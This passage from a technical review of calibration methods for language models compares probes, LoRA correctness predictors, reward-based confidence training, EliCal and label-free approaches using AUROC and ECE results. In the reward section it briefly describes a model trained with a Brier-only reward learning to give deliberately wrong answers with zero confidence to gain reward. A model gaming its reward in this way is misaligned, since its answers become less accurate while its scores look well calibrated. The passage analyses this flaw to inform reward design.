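On HotpotQA, the second and third predictors had almost the same AUROC, 0.736 and 0.738. The adapters' advantage in ranking came from other datasets, mainly school mathematics.

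Some of LoRA's advantage over probes may also arise because both studies took the probe's input from the last layer. Kale tested probes at several depths in five open models and found that calibration was best at around layers 16 to 24 and declined in the final layers. A probe on a middle layer might therefore narrow the gap with LoRA without more labels.

### What the predictor learns

A predictor can rank answers fairly well without evaluating the answers themselves. Suppose half the company's questions are about refunds, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about tax, where it is right 50% of the time. A predictor that uses only the topic would output 0.9 or 0.5, and it would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.74. It would need few labels, since it has just two accuracies to estimate, but it could not tell a right tax answer from a wrong one.

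Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of their predictor's performance came from this kind of shortcut. They kept the questions and correctness labels in the training set but replaced the model's answers with incorrect answer options. The labels no longer described the answers next to them, so the predictor could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It still performed about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than LoRA trained on them. LoRA's advantage must come from learning how answers relate to their questions.

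Another of their experiments suggests that the probe relied heavily on topic. They trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate and usually much smaller model produces to summarise a text's meaning. The classifier did about as well as the probe, even though only the probe had access to the internal layers of the model that wrote the answers.

The LoRA predictors also worked on questions unlike those in training. The training set had almost no social science questions, but the predictors did about as well on them as on other subjects. Predictors trained on multiple-choice questions worked on open-ended ones, and transfer in the other direction was easier. With LoRA and the question in words, a predictor trained only on multiple-choice answers beat a probe trained on open-ended ones. This could matter for label budgets because a program can grade multiple-choice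 answers by comparing letters, while a person or another model has to read open-ended answers.

A predictor can be built on a different model from the one that gave the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a predictor based on Mistral 7B ranked the answers of LLaMA-2 7B better than one based on LLaMA-2 7B itself. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to score the answers of GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The Llama model's scores had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

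In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers on MMLU were correct. When the predictors could read the answers, the Qwen predictor was better for both models, probably because Qwen scores higher on MMLU and can more often recognise a right answer. When the predictors saw only the questions, they did about equally well, and neither had an advantage on its own base model's answers.

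### Pooling graded answers from several models

If predictors depend little on which model wrote the answers, labels collected for one model should help predict another model's errors. Xiao and colleagues tested this on eight models, using about 10,000 graded MMLU answers from each for training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all eight sets together, giving it the name of the model that wrote each answer. For comparison, they trained a separate predictor on each model's answers. The table gives the AUROC on new questions.

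| Model that gave the answers | Predictor trained on that model | Pooled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini, not in the pool | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, not in the pool | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The last two rows are the most useful for a company that changes models. The pooled predictor was trained on no graded answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, but it matched or beat predictors trained on about 10,000 answers from each model. Its ECE on both models was below 0.03. Part of the gain may come from having more training data, since the pooled predictor learned from about 80,000 graded answers and each separate predictor from about 10,000.

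Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to find out what the predictors used. Adding the letter of the chosen answer to the question alone improved accuracy by 7 percentage points for the pooled predictor but by only 4 for the separate predictors. Pooling seems to help most with judging whether an answer fits its question. Adding the full text of the response improved accuracy further, which suggests that the wording of an answer also helps predict whether it is right.

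The pooled predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the version trained on MMLU ranked answers about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896. But its scores were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating the scores on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, lowered the ECE to 0.031.

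### Training on corrected agreement

Repeated answers offer another way to get training targets. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, used them to teach a model to state in one response the confidence that would otherwise require many samples. The method has three steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions with known answers, group answers that mean the same thing, and take each group's share of the samples as its raw confidence.
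2. Fit an isotonic regression that turns these shares into probabilities of being correct.
3. Attach the corrected confidence to the answers in words, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high", and fine-tune the model on the resulting texts.

On MMLU, the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.743 from a single response, compared with 0.646 from grouping 20 sampled answers by meaning without fine-tuning. The gain was smaller for Ministral-8B, from 0.667 to 0.693. The fine-tuned Llama model also answered fewer questions correctly, 53% compared with 61% when the researchers prompted the original model for an answer and a confidence.

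Gold labels play a smaller role here than in the correctness predictors. They determine the isotonic map and help select answers for fine-tuning, but they do not directly set any answer's confidence. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 samples, that answer gets the same confidence as a right answer that appears equally often. An isotonic map of a single score can work with far fewer than 20,000 labels, so many of the questions may serve mainly as fine-tuning data.

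### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates a response and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and nothing discourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in a method they call RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

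$$R = v - (q - v)^2$$

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different risk tolerances.

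Without the first term, the best expected reward for an answer would be −p(1 − p). An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn at most −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. Yang, Yuan and colleagues observed what looks like this problem in *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with a Brier reward alone. Its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 37% to 13%, while its ECE dropped to 0.06. With RLCR, the same model reached 43% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

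A logarithmic score has a similar weakness, even with a reward of 1 for correctness, because its penalty has no upper limit. If the model's confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, so the model would again earn more by giving a surely wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating the answer first and using the logarithmic reward to train only the confidence that follows.

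Both studies compared reinforcement learning with predictors trained on graded answers. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.817 for a probe, and both had an ECE of about 0.02. On medical exam questions, which neither was trained on, the AUROCs were 0.665 and 0.551. Damani and colleagues compared their method, RLCR, with a second model fine-tuned as a correctness classifier. RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC than the classifier on HotpotQA (0.69 against 0.66) but a lower one on mathematics (0.67 against 0.78). On datasets outside the training domain, RLCR had the higher AUROC in both cases, though its average ECE there was 0.21 to 0.25.

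Reinforcement learning uses many more graded answers than the supervised methods that grade one answer per question. The table counts the graded answers each method uses for training, excluding validation and test sets. RLCR samples 32 responses to each question and goes through the questions once. C3RL, Yang and colleagues' method, first has the untrained model answer every question ten times to sort the questions by difficulty. For C3RL, the table counts only those answers.

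| Method | Questions with known answers | Answers per question | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Pooled predictor | about 10,000 | 8 | about 80,000 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 15,000 | 32 | 480,000 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 20,000 | 32 | 640,000 |
| C3RL, sorting only | 106,000 | 10 | 1,060,000 |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 20,000 | 100 | 2,000,000 |

In one experiment, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained for 24,000 steps with eight samples each, or 192,000 samples in total, though smaller runs might have worked too. Judging those samples was also cheap because the solutions were already known, whereas the company would have to pay someone to judge all 32 responses to each customer question.

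RLCR's verdicts also do more than teach confidence, since the same training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 40% to 62%. If only the confidence needs to change, a supervised loss can get more out of each verdict. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows why for a model that picks one of several options. Let the model pick option a with probability p_a, and let c_a be 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. With a reward of c_a − p_a, the average update is

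$$\sum_a p_a (c_a - p_a)\nabla \log p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. On average, reinforcement learning therefore moves the weights in the direction that lowers the Brier score, but each update depends on which option the model happened to sample. If the correct option is known, minimising the Brier score directly leads to the same optimum without that noise.

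ConfTuner does the same for stated confidence. Its loss for one graded answer is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where q_i is the probability that the model states a confidence of i%. One verdict y adjusts the probabilities of all 101 possible statements at once, whereas reinforcement learning tries one statement per response. No such sum is practical over all the reasoning a model might write before its answer, so RLCR has to sample. A company that is satisfied with its model's answers and wants only to know which are likely to be wrong can avoid this cost by training on a few thousand graded answers.

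## Training on self-consistency first and on gold labels second

Even a few thousand labelled answers may cost more than a company can pay, but unlabelled questions are usually plentiful. EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration), a training method designed by Ni and colleagues, uses unlabelled questions to reduce the number of labelled ones needed. It first trains a predictor to estimate how consistently the model will answer a question, which requires no gold labels. It then trains the same predictor further on a small labelled set. With 1,000 labelled questions, the predictor ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers almost as well as one trained on 567,647.

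### The two stages

The predictor consists of LoRA adapters in every linear layer of the language model and a final linear layer that outputs the confidence. It takes only the question as input, so it gives a confidence before the model writes an answer. A company could therefore send a question to its staff, or have the model search for information, without generating an answer first. However, unlike Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA predictor, it cannot detect a mistake in the answer.

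To produce the training targets, the model answers each question 21 times. For its main answer it picks the most probable token at every step, and it draws the other 20 answers at random. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compares each of the 20 with the main answer and decides whether the two mean the same. The first-stage target is the share that agree, which is the self-consistency of the main answer:

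$$s(q) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ agrees with the main answer}]$$

Training minimises the mean squared difference between this target and the predictor's output ĉ:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \left(\hat{c}(q) - s(q)\right)^2$$

In the main experiments N was 567,647. The second stage starts from the weights that the first produced and minimises the same squared error over the small labelled set, with a different target, the share of the 20 answers that are correct:

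$$a(q) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}]$$

Suppose 16 of the 20 answers agree with the main answer, so the self-consistency target s is 0.8. If the main answer is right, the 16 are right and the other four are wrong (unless the question has several right answers), so the gold-label target a is also 0.8. If the main answer is wrong, the 16 are wrong and a is at most 0.2. Gold labels therefore leave the target unchanged on questions that the model gets right. They lower it most on questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, so the second stage has to learn to recognize those questions.

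*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the first stage to work from the question alone. It argues that a pretrained model's confidence in the meanings of its answers tends to be calibrated if, before writing the first token, the model can predict how its answers will be distributed among those meanings. One can test this condition without gold labels by training a small LoRA adapter to predict the meaning of the answer.

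EliCal's first stage trains a predictor to estimate the model's self-consistency, and the predictor mostly learned to do so. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.712 after the first stage alone, compared with 0.736 for self-consistency measured directly from 20 answers. The predictor needs only one pass over each question, whereas measuring self-consistency requires generating 20 extra answers.

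### HonestyBench

Ni and colleagues trained and tested EliCal on HonestyBench, which they built from ten public datasets of factual questions with free-form answers. Five of the datasets supply both training and test questions. The last column gives the share of test questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

| Dataset | Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 87,925 | 3,610 | 41% |
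| TriviaQA | 87,622 | 11,313 | 60% |
| HotpotQA | 90,447 | 7,405 | 33% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 167,454 | 12,576 | 32% |
| ParaRel | 134,199 | 3,000 | 50% |

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki) require combining several facts, and ParaRel fills templates with names and other facts. The other five sets, SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA, provide 32,805 questions used only for testing. HonestyBench includes three models' answers to every question, along with judgments of whether the answers agree and whether they are correct.

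Ni and colleagues weight each dataset by its number of test questions when they average results. 2Wiki therefore accounts for a third of the average over the first five datasets, and PopQA for 43% of the average over the other five.

### Ranking with 1,000 labelled questions

Ni and colleagues compared EliCal with labels-only training, which uses the same adapters and final layer but skips the first stage. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B.

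| Method | Labelled questions | Five training datasets | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over 20 answers | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| First stage alone | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Labels-only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Labels-only | 567,647 | 0.862 | 0.858 |
| EliCal | 567,647 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

On the five training datasets, training on a thousand labelled questions alone did no better than training on self-consistency, which needs no labels. Training on self-consistency first and then on a thousand labelled questions raised the AUROC to 0.844. When all the labels were used, training on self-consistency first made almost no difference on either group of datasets.

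Ni and colleagues describe EliCal's result as about 98% of the performance of full supervision, which is 0.844 divided by 0.862. By that measure a random score would already reach 58%, because guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The share of the gain over guessing is more informative:

$$\frac{0.844 - 0.5}{0.862 - 0.5} \approx 95\%$$

For labels-only training with 1,000 questions, the same calculation gives 65%.

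The difference in AUROC affects how many wrong answers a review misses. Suppose 400 of the company's 1,000 answers are wrong and its staff review the 400 answers with the lowest confidence. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, staff would miss about 160 wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.734, about 115 at 0.844 and about 107 at 0.862. If they chose 400 answers at random, they would miss 240 on average.

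The results were weaker for other models, especially Llama-3-8B. These are AUROCs on the five training datasets.

| Model | Self-consistency | Labels-only, 1,000 | EliCal, 1,000 | Labels-only, all | EliCal's share of the full gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.833 | 0.858 | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.833 | 89% |

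Adding the first stage closed 86% of the gap between training on 1,000 labels and training on all of them for Qwen2.5-7B, and 56% for Llama. The difference may be partly because Llama's first stage copied its target less well. Measured self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.774, but the first stage alone reached only 0.720. With Llama, sampling 20 answers to each question could get within about two points of EliCal without any training.

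### Where the labels changed the ranking

For Qwen2.5-7B, self-consistency ranked answers well on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but was little better than guessing on 2Wiki and ParaRel. The model's average combines these two groups. The table averages them separately, weighting Ni and colleagues' result for each dataset by its number of test questions.

| Method | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA | 2Wiki, ParaRel |
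|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over 20 answers | 0.853 | 0.569 |
| First stage alone | 0.819 | 0.558 |
| Labels-only, 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.766 |
| EliCal, 1,000 | 0.857 | 0.825 |
| Labels-only, all | 0.872 | 0.848 |

On the first group, most of EliCal's ranking ability came from the first stage. The labelled questions added about four points, which brought the predictor level with self-consistency over 20 answers. On TriviaQA, directly measured self-consistency scored higher than every trained predictor, including those trained on all the labels (0.902 against at most 0.891). A predictor that uses only the question has less information than a method that compares 20 answers.

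Ni and colleagues call the second stage calibration and say it bridges the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy. On 2Wiki and ParaRel, the gold labels also gave the predictor most of its ability to tell which questions the model gets wrong. The second stage raised the AUROC from 0.544 to 0.821 on 2Wiki and from 0.621 to 0.843 on ParaRel. No recalibration map that keeps the order of the first-stage scores could have done this.

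It did so with few labels per dataset. Ni and colleagues drew the 1,000 questions at random from the whole training set, so about 295 would have come from 2Wiki and 236 from ParaRel. That may have been enough because the questions in each set resemble one another. If the model is usually right on one ParaRel template and usually wrong on another, a predictor can learn the difference from a handful of labels per template, much as one could separate refund questions from tax questions in the earlier example.

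EliCal also beat labels-only training on these two datasets, 0.825 to 0.766, even though its first stage had barely learned to rank their answers. This result is harder to explain. The first stage trained the adapters on about 300,000 questions from the two sets, which may have taught them to represent differences between questions that were useful in the second stage. If so, a different first-stage target might have helped too. Training the first stage to predict something unrelated, such as answer length, would show how much of the gain depends on self-consistency. For Llama on 2Wiki, labels-only training with 1,000 questions did better than EliCal, with an AUROC of 0.771 compared with 0.748.

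### Size and ranking

The ECE results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the five training datasets, show why the ranking matters more than the size of the scores when judging EliCal.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over 20 answers | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| First stage alone | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| DACA | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Labels-only, 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EliCal, 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

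Ni and colleagues applied Thermometer and DACA, the two temperature methods described earlier, to the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10. A temperature of 7 moves probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.34 and 0.66, so nearly all scores end up close to the model's average accuracy of 43%.

Ni and colleagues' description of labels-only training does not match their figures. They write that EliCal and labels-only training have similarly low ECE in most cases, and suggest that with few labels the labels-only predictor learns little more than the average accuracy. The ECEs may be similar with larger label sets, but with 1,000 labelled questions the ECE was 0.15 for labels-only training and 0.05 for EliCal. A predictor that gave every question a confidence of 0.43 would have an ECE of 0.17 on TriviaQA,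 where the model is right 60% of the time, and about 0.11 on average. The labels-only predictor was therefore worse calibrated than a constant score, although it ranked answers far better than a constant can.

Its poor calibration is probably the easier fault to correct. A recalibration map fitted on a few dozen labels from each dataset might remove much of the calibration error but would leave the AUROC near 0.73. Of the methods in the table, only EliCal had both a low ECE and a high AUROC.

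### What the count of 1,000 leaves out

The 1,000 labelled questions come with 20 verdicts each, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between two such verdicts, then for estimating average accuracy the 20 are worth about

$$\frac{20}{1 + 19\rho}$$

verdicts on separate questions. With ρ = 0.5, an invented value, this is 1.9. The 1,000 questions would then be worth about 1,900 single verdicts, and the figure for training a predictor may be similar.

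Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded the answers against the datasets' reference answers. The same model had earlier checked whether the sampled answers agreed with the main answer, so its mistakes can affect both training targets and the test verdicts. For example, if it tends to treat a city and the surrounding region as the same place, it will overstate both agreement and correctness on such questions. Such mistakes could make self-consistency look like a better guide to correctness than it is, but it is unclear how much they affected the results.

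Deciding when to stop training used many more labels. Developers usually save copies of a predictor's weights, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that does best on validation data. Ni and colleagues chose the checkpoints for all trained methods on the in-domain test set, which has 37,904 labelled questions. Picking the best of a few checkpoints on such a large set probably inflates the AUROC only slightly. But a predictor trained on 1,000 examples can quickly start to memorise them, and a company would have only its own labels for deciding when to stop. If it set aside 200 of its 1,000 labels for this, it would have 800 left for training, and its choice of checkpoint would be much less reliable.

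The labels-only predictors had the same help, so the comparison between the methods is fairer than the absolute count. EliCal also did better on the five other datasets, whose questions Ni and colleagues did not use to choose checkpoints. It led labels-only training by 7 points on those datasets with 1,000 labelled questions.

Turning a confidence into a decision also requires a threshold. Ni and colleagues accepted answers above a threshold, rejected the rest, and measured how often these decisions matched the verdicts. They set the threshold for each dataset on 20% of its test questions, or about 7,600 labels across the five training datasets. A company that already knows how many answers its staff can review could skip this step and send them the answers with the lowest confidence.

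The experiments used at least 1,000 labelled questions, so they do not show how few would have been enough. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the first stage already ranked answers well, a few hundred might have given a similar result. On datasets like 2Wiki and ParaRel, the model has to learn the ranking from the labels, so a much smaller set would probably have done noticeably worse.

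Ni and colleagues also tried leaving out the adapters and training only the final linear layer, which has far fewer weights. EliCal again beat labels-only training, most clearly when labels were few, though both methods did worse than with adapters. This suggests that having too many weights to fit does not fully explain why the labels-only predictor did poorly with 1,000 questions.

### Transfer to another question format

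The term "out-of-domain" may overstate how much the five datasets that Ni and colleagues held out for testing differ from the training data. Both groups contain free-form factual questions, most of them from Wikipedia. With enough labels, EliCal and labels-only training had the same AUROC on the held-out datasets.

MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a harder test. Ni and colleagues applied the predictors to it without training them on any of its questions. EliCal beat labels-only training at every label count, up to the full 567,647 labelled questions. Ni and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the numbers, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

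Both predictors in this comparison were trained on every available gold label and differed only in whether they were first trained on self-consistency. They performed equally well on free-form questions, but a difference appeared when the format changed. Ni and colleagues attribute it to the first stage, which they think draws on signals inside the model that depend less on the dataset. Learning to predict whether the model will answer consistently may carry over to exam questions better than learning which kinds of Wikipedia question it gets wrong.

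Transfer matters to the company in both stages. It has 1,000 customer questions, not half a million, so it would probably have to run the first stage on public questions and the second on its own. Ni and colleagues found that adding more questions improved the first stage by less and less. They did not test using different kinds of questions in the two stages, as the company would.

### Choosing the first-stage target

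Sampling 20 answers to each of 567,647 questions means generating 11.4 million answers. Most of them may be unnecessary, even though fewer samples give a rougher estimate for each question.

If the true probability of agreement is 0.8, the standard error is 0.09 with 20 samples and 0.28 with two. But the squared error separates into two parts. Let s be the true probability that a sampled answer agrees with the main one, and s_k the share observed in k samples. For a predictor that outputs ĉ, the expected loss is

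$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{c} - s_k)^2\right] = (\hat{c} - s)^2 + \frac{s(1-s)}{k}$$

Only the second part depends on k, and the predictor can't affect it, so the best output is s whether k is 2 or 20. Using fewer samples makes each target noisier, but the noise averages out over hundreds of thousands of questions.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) extends this idea by treating each comparison of two answers as a yes-or-no observation. One observation is a poor measure of self-consistency on its question, but observations pooled over many questions are enough to learn how self-consistency depends on a model's features. The method then adjusts the predicted score using isotonic regression fitted to agreement instead of correctness. In 36 combinations of model and dataset, the predicted self-consistency tracked whether the answers were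 correct.

More samples reduce noise in the target, but they do not help if the model consistently gives a wrong answer, so the choice of signal can matter more than the number of samples. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) compares two signals for training a model's stated confidence without gold labels. The first is self-consistency over ten answers, and the second is a normalised form of the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

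| Signal | ECE of the signal itself | ECE after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over 10 answers | 0.093 | 0.432 |
| Normalised probability of "true" | 0.065 | 0.050 |

The normalised probability of "true" was the better calibrated signal even before training. Training on self-consistency made its errors much larger, and the model ended up worse calibrated than before any training. Most self-consistency scores were close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike, so the model had few examples of when to state low confidence.

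EliCal's first stage did not have this effect. Its ECE was 0.13, slightly better than the 0.16 of the self-consistency scores it learned from. It trains a separate numerical output rather than the model's stated confidence, and it uses many more questions, which may explain the difference. Still, other signals in HonestyBench suggest self-consistency was not always the best target. On 2Wiki, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.732 when the prompt included ten examples, compared with 0.554 for self-consistency. Using both signals in the first stage might have reduced the number of gold labels needed to correct the ranking there.

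The selection of training questions can also cause problems. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, whose plan was fixed in advance. The model answered each question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan kept only questions on which the most frequent answer was right, which removed the cases where the model was consistently wrong and probably most of the low targets. Gold labels change EliCal's target the most in those consistently wrong cases, so a small labelled set should include them.

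### Using gold labels before unlabelled questions

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, combined the two kinds of question in the opposite order. Their method, WHAT, trains a model to say that it is unsure when it does not know an answer. It starts with 2,000 labelled questions per dataset and proceeds in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the labelled questions, let it produce several candidate responses to each, and train a small network to rank them. A correct answer ranks highest, followed by an admission of uncertainty on a question the model cannot answer, then an unnecessary admission of uncertainty, and last a wrong answer.
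2. Generate candidate responses to the unlabelled questions. Keep the response with the best combination of the small network's score and the model's own probability.
3. Fine-tune the model on the responses that were kept.

The small network has three layers and takes the model's internal state at a middle layer as input. It is the "weak" supervisor in the title, and the full language model is the "strong" learner. Xie and colleagues count a question as one the model can answer if more than 10% of the model's responses to it are correct, so each labelled question again requires several verdicts.

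WHAT produces a response that either admits uncertainty or does not, rather than a number, so ECE and AUROC do not apply. Xie and colleagues instead average two rates: how often the model admits uncertainty on questions it cannot answer, and how often it does not on questions it can. A model that never admits uncertainty scores 50. On PopQA, Llama-3-8B scored 67.3 when fine-tuned on the labelled questions alone and 72.5 with WHAT. Across three models and three datasets, the version that ranks all the candidates together gained 3.4 to 6.5 points over fine-tuning on the labelled questions.

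Much of that gain came before any training on unlabelled questions. For Llama on PopQA, using the small network to choose among candidate responses raised the score from 67.3 to 70.8. The final fine-tuning, on responses to 10,868 unlabelled questions, added the remaining 1.7 points.

The order of the stages may partly explain why the unlabelled questions contributed so little. WHAT sets the targets for these questions by combining the model's own probabilities with the output of a network trained on the gold labels, so the targets mostly extend what the network learned from the 2,000 labelled questions. EliCal instead measures the model's agreement with itself on every unlabelled question, which provides information that its gold labels do not contain. WHAT also had far fewer unlabelled questions, and Xie and colleagues did not test whether half a million would have made a larger difference.

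## Where cheap signals fail without gold labels

EliCal and WHAT both use at least 1,000 labelled questions, while Self-Calibration, from *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses none. It was designed to save computation by letting a model stop generating new attempts once its confidence in one is high enough.

### What training without labels achieves

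The method has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question several times, with a sampling temperature that adapts to keep the answers varied.
2. A prompt asks the model whether each answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is the raw confidence c.
3. Each distinct answer y gets a soft self-consistency score, in which every sampled answer counts in proportion to its raw confidence:

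$$\text{SSC}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

4. Fine-tuning moves the probability of "Yes" towards this score. A second term in the loss trains the model to reproduce its high-scoring answers.

Suppose three of four samples give the answer 12, with raw confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth gives 15, with a confidence of 0.6. The soft score for 12 is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, while plain self-consistency is 0.75.

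Huang and colleagues trained three small open models on 2,000 questions from each of nine datasets and tested them on six. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and test set, while AUROC rose in 13 and fell in five. The table shows some of these results.

| Model and test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 13.7% | 3.8% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
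| Qwen2.5-7B, object counting | 72.4% | 5.8% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, MathQA | 13.2% | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Qwen's initial ECE on object counting equals its accuracy, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to zero. A few dozen labels could have corrected that error too. Training also changed the answers, so the AUROCs before and after training are measured on different sets of answers. Still, ranking improved in 13 cases without any gold labels, which is a real gain.

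The gain depends on repeated answers being right more often than others, which consistency alone cannot guarantee. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models to be consistent across related questions, but they combine this goal with a loss on ground-truth data or rewards to rule out trivial solutions, such as answering "yes" to everything, which would be perfectly consistent.

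### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 questions ask whether customers can reclaim a tax on returned goods. The model answers "yes" every time because nearly all its training text describes a rule that allowed this. That rule could still apply, or it could have changed last month. The company also uses a judge model, trained on similar text, whose verdicts on the first model's answers stand in for gold labels.

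| | Old-rule world | New-rule world |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | yes | yes |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge model's verdict | correct | correct |
| Share of answers that are correct | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gold label on any one answer | right | wrong |

Without labels, the company can observe only the first three rows, which are identical in both worlds. Any method that uses only these rows must therefore produce the same confidence q in both. Its calibration error on the tax questions is 1 − q in the old-rule world and q in the new-rule world. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A million more unlabelled tax questions would not help, because the three rows would still be the same in both worlds.

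*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two explanations predict the same data on which of two options people prefer, no test can tell them apart better than a coin toss, however large the sample. The test's two error rates always add up to 1.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a similar result for panels of models that label items as true or false. Let θ be the share of items that are true and u a pattern of verdicts from the panel. Then

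$$P(u) = \theta\,P(u \mid \text{true}) + (1-\theta)\,P(u \mid \text{false})$$

If both conditional probabilities equal P(u), the equation holds for every θ between 0 and 1, so without further assumptions the verdicts carry no information about θ. A 95% confidence interval that is valid in all such cases must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. Assuming that true items get "true" verdicts at least as often as false items do does not help, because the two rates could still be equal.

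Outside knowledge of the panel's error rates narrows the range. Suppose labelled data show that a judge accepts at least 90% of right answers and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of the company's answers, Chen and colleagues' bounds put the share of right answers between 62.5% and 77.8%. To use these bounds, the company has to be sure those error rates apply to its own questions.

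Unlabelled data can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose we ask a model for its confidence that a refund is due, then separately for its confidence that it is not due, and over the same cases the answers average 0.9 and 0.3. The true frequencies add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.2, so they must be off by at least 0.2 in total. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, turns such contradictions into lower bounds on calibration error, and found bounds of 0.029 to 0.194 in seven combinations of predictor and dataset. But averages of 0.9 and 0.1 would pass the check even if no refund were ever due, so a bound of zero doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

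### How often consistent answers are wrong

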